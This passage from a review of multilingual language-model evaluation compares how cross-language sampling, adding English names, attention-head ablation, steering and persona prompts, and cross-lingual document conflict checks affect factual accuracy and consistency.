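The methods in the last two rows made the same number of attempts and selected answers the same way, so the extra 9 to 14 points come from changing language. A single attempt in a well-chosen language beat thirteen attempts in the language of the question. On CLIKE, accuracy in Bengali rose from 44.4% with direct answers to 69.1% with the last method. Accuracy in Hindi hardly changed (65.1% to 65.6%), though the sample was small. None of the 17 languages has as little text as Igbo or Hausa.

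This seems to conflict with Wu and colleagues, who found that always translating into English worked better than letting the model decide whether to translate. But two-thirds of that difference came from the odd Korean results. The tests also differ, because English suits exam questions that people wrote in English, while a fact about an Argentine lawyer is more likely to appear in Spanish.

Selecting the right answer is the weak point. On ECLeKTic, at least one of the thirteen attempts was right for 81.7% of questions, but the program selected a right answer for only 59.3%. The first figure overstates what the model knows, since thirteen guesses will sometimes include a right answer by luck. Thirteen attempts in the original language included a right answer for 71.6% of questions. Diskind and colleagues also tried a selection method that can prefer an answer found in only a few languages,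 in case a local fact appears in just one or two. With one attempt in each of thirteen languages, it scored 54.0%, against 53.4% for a majority vote, a difference too small to show which is better.

Searching also made answers more consistent. With an attempt in each of thirteen languages, the share of answers that matched between languages rose from 49.8% to 74.1%. Diskind and colleagues calculate that better accuracy alone would have raised it to 68.1%. They present the other 6 points as a further benefit, but this is doubtful. Two right answers will usually match anyway, and a right answer can't match a wrong one, so most of those 6 points probably come from wrong answers that now match. Bilingual readers who compare answers would then see fewer mismatches to warn them of an error.

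Asking the model to answer in two languages within one reply is a poor check. When Diskind and colleagues had models do this, the answer stayed the same after the first change of language in 99% of cases. A reader is more likely to find a difference by asking in separate chats.

### Adding a name the model recognises

Readers can try adding a name's English spelling, as in "フランス (France)" for a question in Japanese. This raised accuracy in all 12 open models in the 2025 study of names by Liu and colleagues. It worked better than replacing the original name, perhaps because the original question stays intact.

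| Model | Accuracy before, % | With the English name added, % | Right in both languages before, % | With the English name added, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1B | 51 | 58 | 51 | 60 |
| Gemma 12B | 73 | 76 | 78 | 83 |
| OLMo 1B | 27 | 31 | 27 | 28 |
| OLMo 13B | 43 | 56 | 39 | 55 |

The last two columns show the share of facts a model got right in both of two languages, out of those it got right in at least one, averaged over pairs drawn from 17 languages. Among the multilingual Gemma models, the largest gained least, which suggests that the strongest current models would gain little. Larger versions of the mostly English OLMo gained more, because they have learned more facts in English and a name that connects the question to those facts helps them more. Languages that don't use the Latin alphabet benefited most.

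This takes almost no extra work, since only the name needs translating. However, the test supplied the English names, which a reader may not know. English may also be the wrong choice for a local subject, since Piratla and colleagues got good results by spelling names as they appear in the fact's source language.

### Changing the model's internal numbers

People who run an open model can look for the parts that cause a problem and switch them off. Ki and colleagues tried this on query-language preference in three models with 8 billion parameters each. They estimated how much each attention head, a part of a layer that controls how much each earlier word fragment influences the next one, favoured the answer from the article in the same language as the question, French or English. They then removed the eight heads with the strongest effect, either setting their output to zero or replacing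 it with its average.

Both versions cut the language gap by an average of 4.8 points. Removing eight random heads cut it by 1.3 or 2.1 points, depending on the version, so the chosen heads are involved in the preference. But a gap of about 55 points remained, whereas the small trained adapters described earlier nearly eliminated it. In Llama, replacing the heads' output with its average reduced the gap in the probability of the original answer from 29.9 to 9.1 points, but the gap in the answers themselves fell only from 63.0 to 55.9. The model became less confident in its answers but didn't often change them. Ki and colleagues warn that removing more heads could affect other behaviour.

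A different method, INCLINE, shifts the internal numbers for a question in another language towards those for English, using a conversion learned from translated text. Qi, Wang and colleagues tested it on Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 4B and Aya Expanse 8B in *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models* (2026). It made almost no difference on exam and commonsense questions. On simple facts, it made all three models less consistent and less accurate, and Aya's accuracy fell from 39.5% to 23.5%. INCLINE's developers had reported gains, and Qi and colleagues suggest it may be sensitive to its settings and to the translated text. RoSh, which improved true-or-false verdicts in the study by Ahmad and colleagues, also moves other languages' numbers towards English, so the general idea can work, but a developer would have to test it on each model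 and task.

Manev did the reverse, trying to make Gemma 3 12B answer English questions as it would in German, Spanish or Bulgarian. One method, steering, uses questions that the model answers differently in English and, say, Bulgarian. Manev recorded the model's internal numbers once with the answer it preferred in Bulgarian and once with the answer it preferred in English, then averaged the differences. Adding this average to the numbers in one layer pushes the English answers towards the Bulgarian ones. To find a good layer and strength, Manev tried 720 combinations for each language and way of pairing the answers.

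A much simpler method was to tell the model to adopt the perspective of a typical person born, raised and living in Bulgaria. In the main comparison, this instruction reduced the average Jensen–Shannon distance between the English and Bulgarian answers from 0.583 to 0.490, while steering reduced it to 0.504. For German, the instruction reduced the distance from 0.524 to 0.396 and steering reduced it to 0.436. Small trained adapters also changed the answers, but did no better than the instruction in this comparison.

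Steering also affected facts that had needed no change. In one setting, the Bulgarian version made the results worse for 182 ordinary facts and better for only 36. The instruction hardly affected such facts, but it had a large effect on questions about everyday life, such as whether shops close on a Tuesday afternoon. The model chose the local custom over the English-speaking one 86% of the time with the instruction and about a third of the time without it. Some of those questions rely on stereotypes, so choosing the local custom isn't always an improvement.

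None of this shows that steering corrects errors. Manev counted steering as successful when it moved answers closer to those in the other language. Often neither answer was wrong, as with Russia and France for Boris Spassky's citizenship.

### What each method costs and what it hides

The methods differ in how much work they add to each question and in whether the reader can tell that the model's answers disagree.

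| Method | Extra work per question | Depends on translation? | Disagreement between answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote over ten answers | Nine more answers, which can run at the same time | No | Hidden, unless the service shows the split |
| English first | One or two translations, in sequence | Yes | Hidden, because there is only one answer |
| Five added translations | Five translations, then a longer prompt | Yes, in five languages | Hidden, because there is only one answer |
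| Thirteen attempts across languages | Twelve more answers and a selection step | Yes | The service can see it, but the reader usually can't |
| English name added | Finding one name | Only for the name | Not revealed |
| Removing heads or steering | Very little, after a long set-up | No | Hidden, because the answers move closer together |

Running attempts at the same time limits the delay but not the cost, so thirteen attempts could make a free service for Swahili speakers much more expensive to run. A single attempt in a well-chosen language gives much of the benefit for far less money. For a language that the model translates badly, voting at least avoids that problem.

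A service that already answers both the original question and its English translation could warn the reader when the two answers differ and show both in the reader's language. Wu and colleagues instead trained a small program to choose between the two answers. This doubled the number of answers generated but raised average accuracy only from 81.7% to 82.3%. At least one of the two answers was right 88.3% of the time, so the program sometimes discarded the right one. A warning would require a reliable way to tell a difference in meaning from a difference in wording, which is hardest in the languages where the warning would be most useful.

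Companies whose chatbots answer from company documents can check those documents for conflicts between languages before anyone asks a question. The method in *Discrepancy Detection at the Data Level* takes a question based on a document in one language and answers it once from that document and again from related passages in another language. A model then labels the two answers as compatible, contradictory or culturally different, or marks the passages as having too little information. All the questions stay in one language, so a mistranslated question can't create a false conflict. Readers don't have to wait for the check, and an editor can correct an outdated page before a chatbot repeats it.

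Reporting conflicts while answering is harder. *X-MADAM-RAG* (2026) describes a system that tries to preserve disagreements between Chinese and English sources instead of silently choosing one. When the test passages no longer stated their answers in a fixed pattern, the system did worse than asking a model once. A version given the correct answers from each passage still worked perfectly, so the main difficulty was finding what each source claimed rather than reporting that the claims conflicted.
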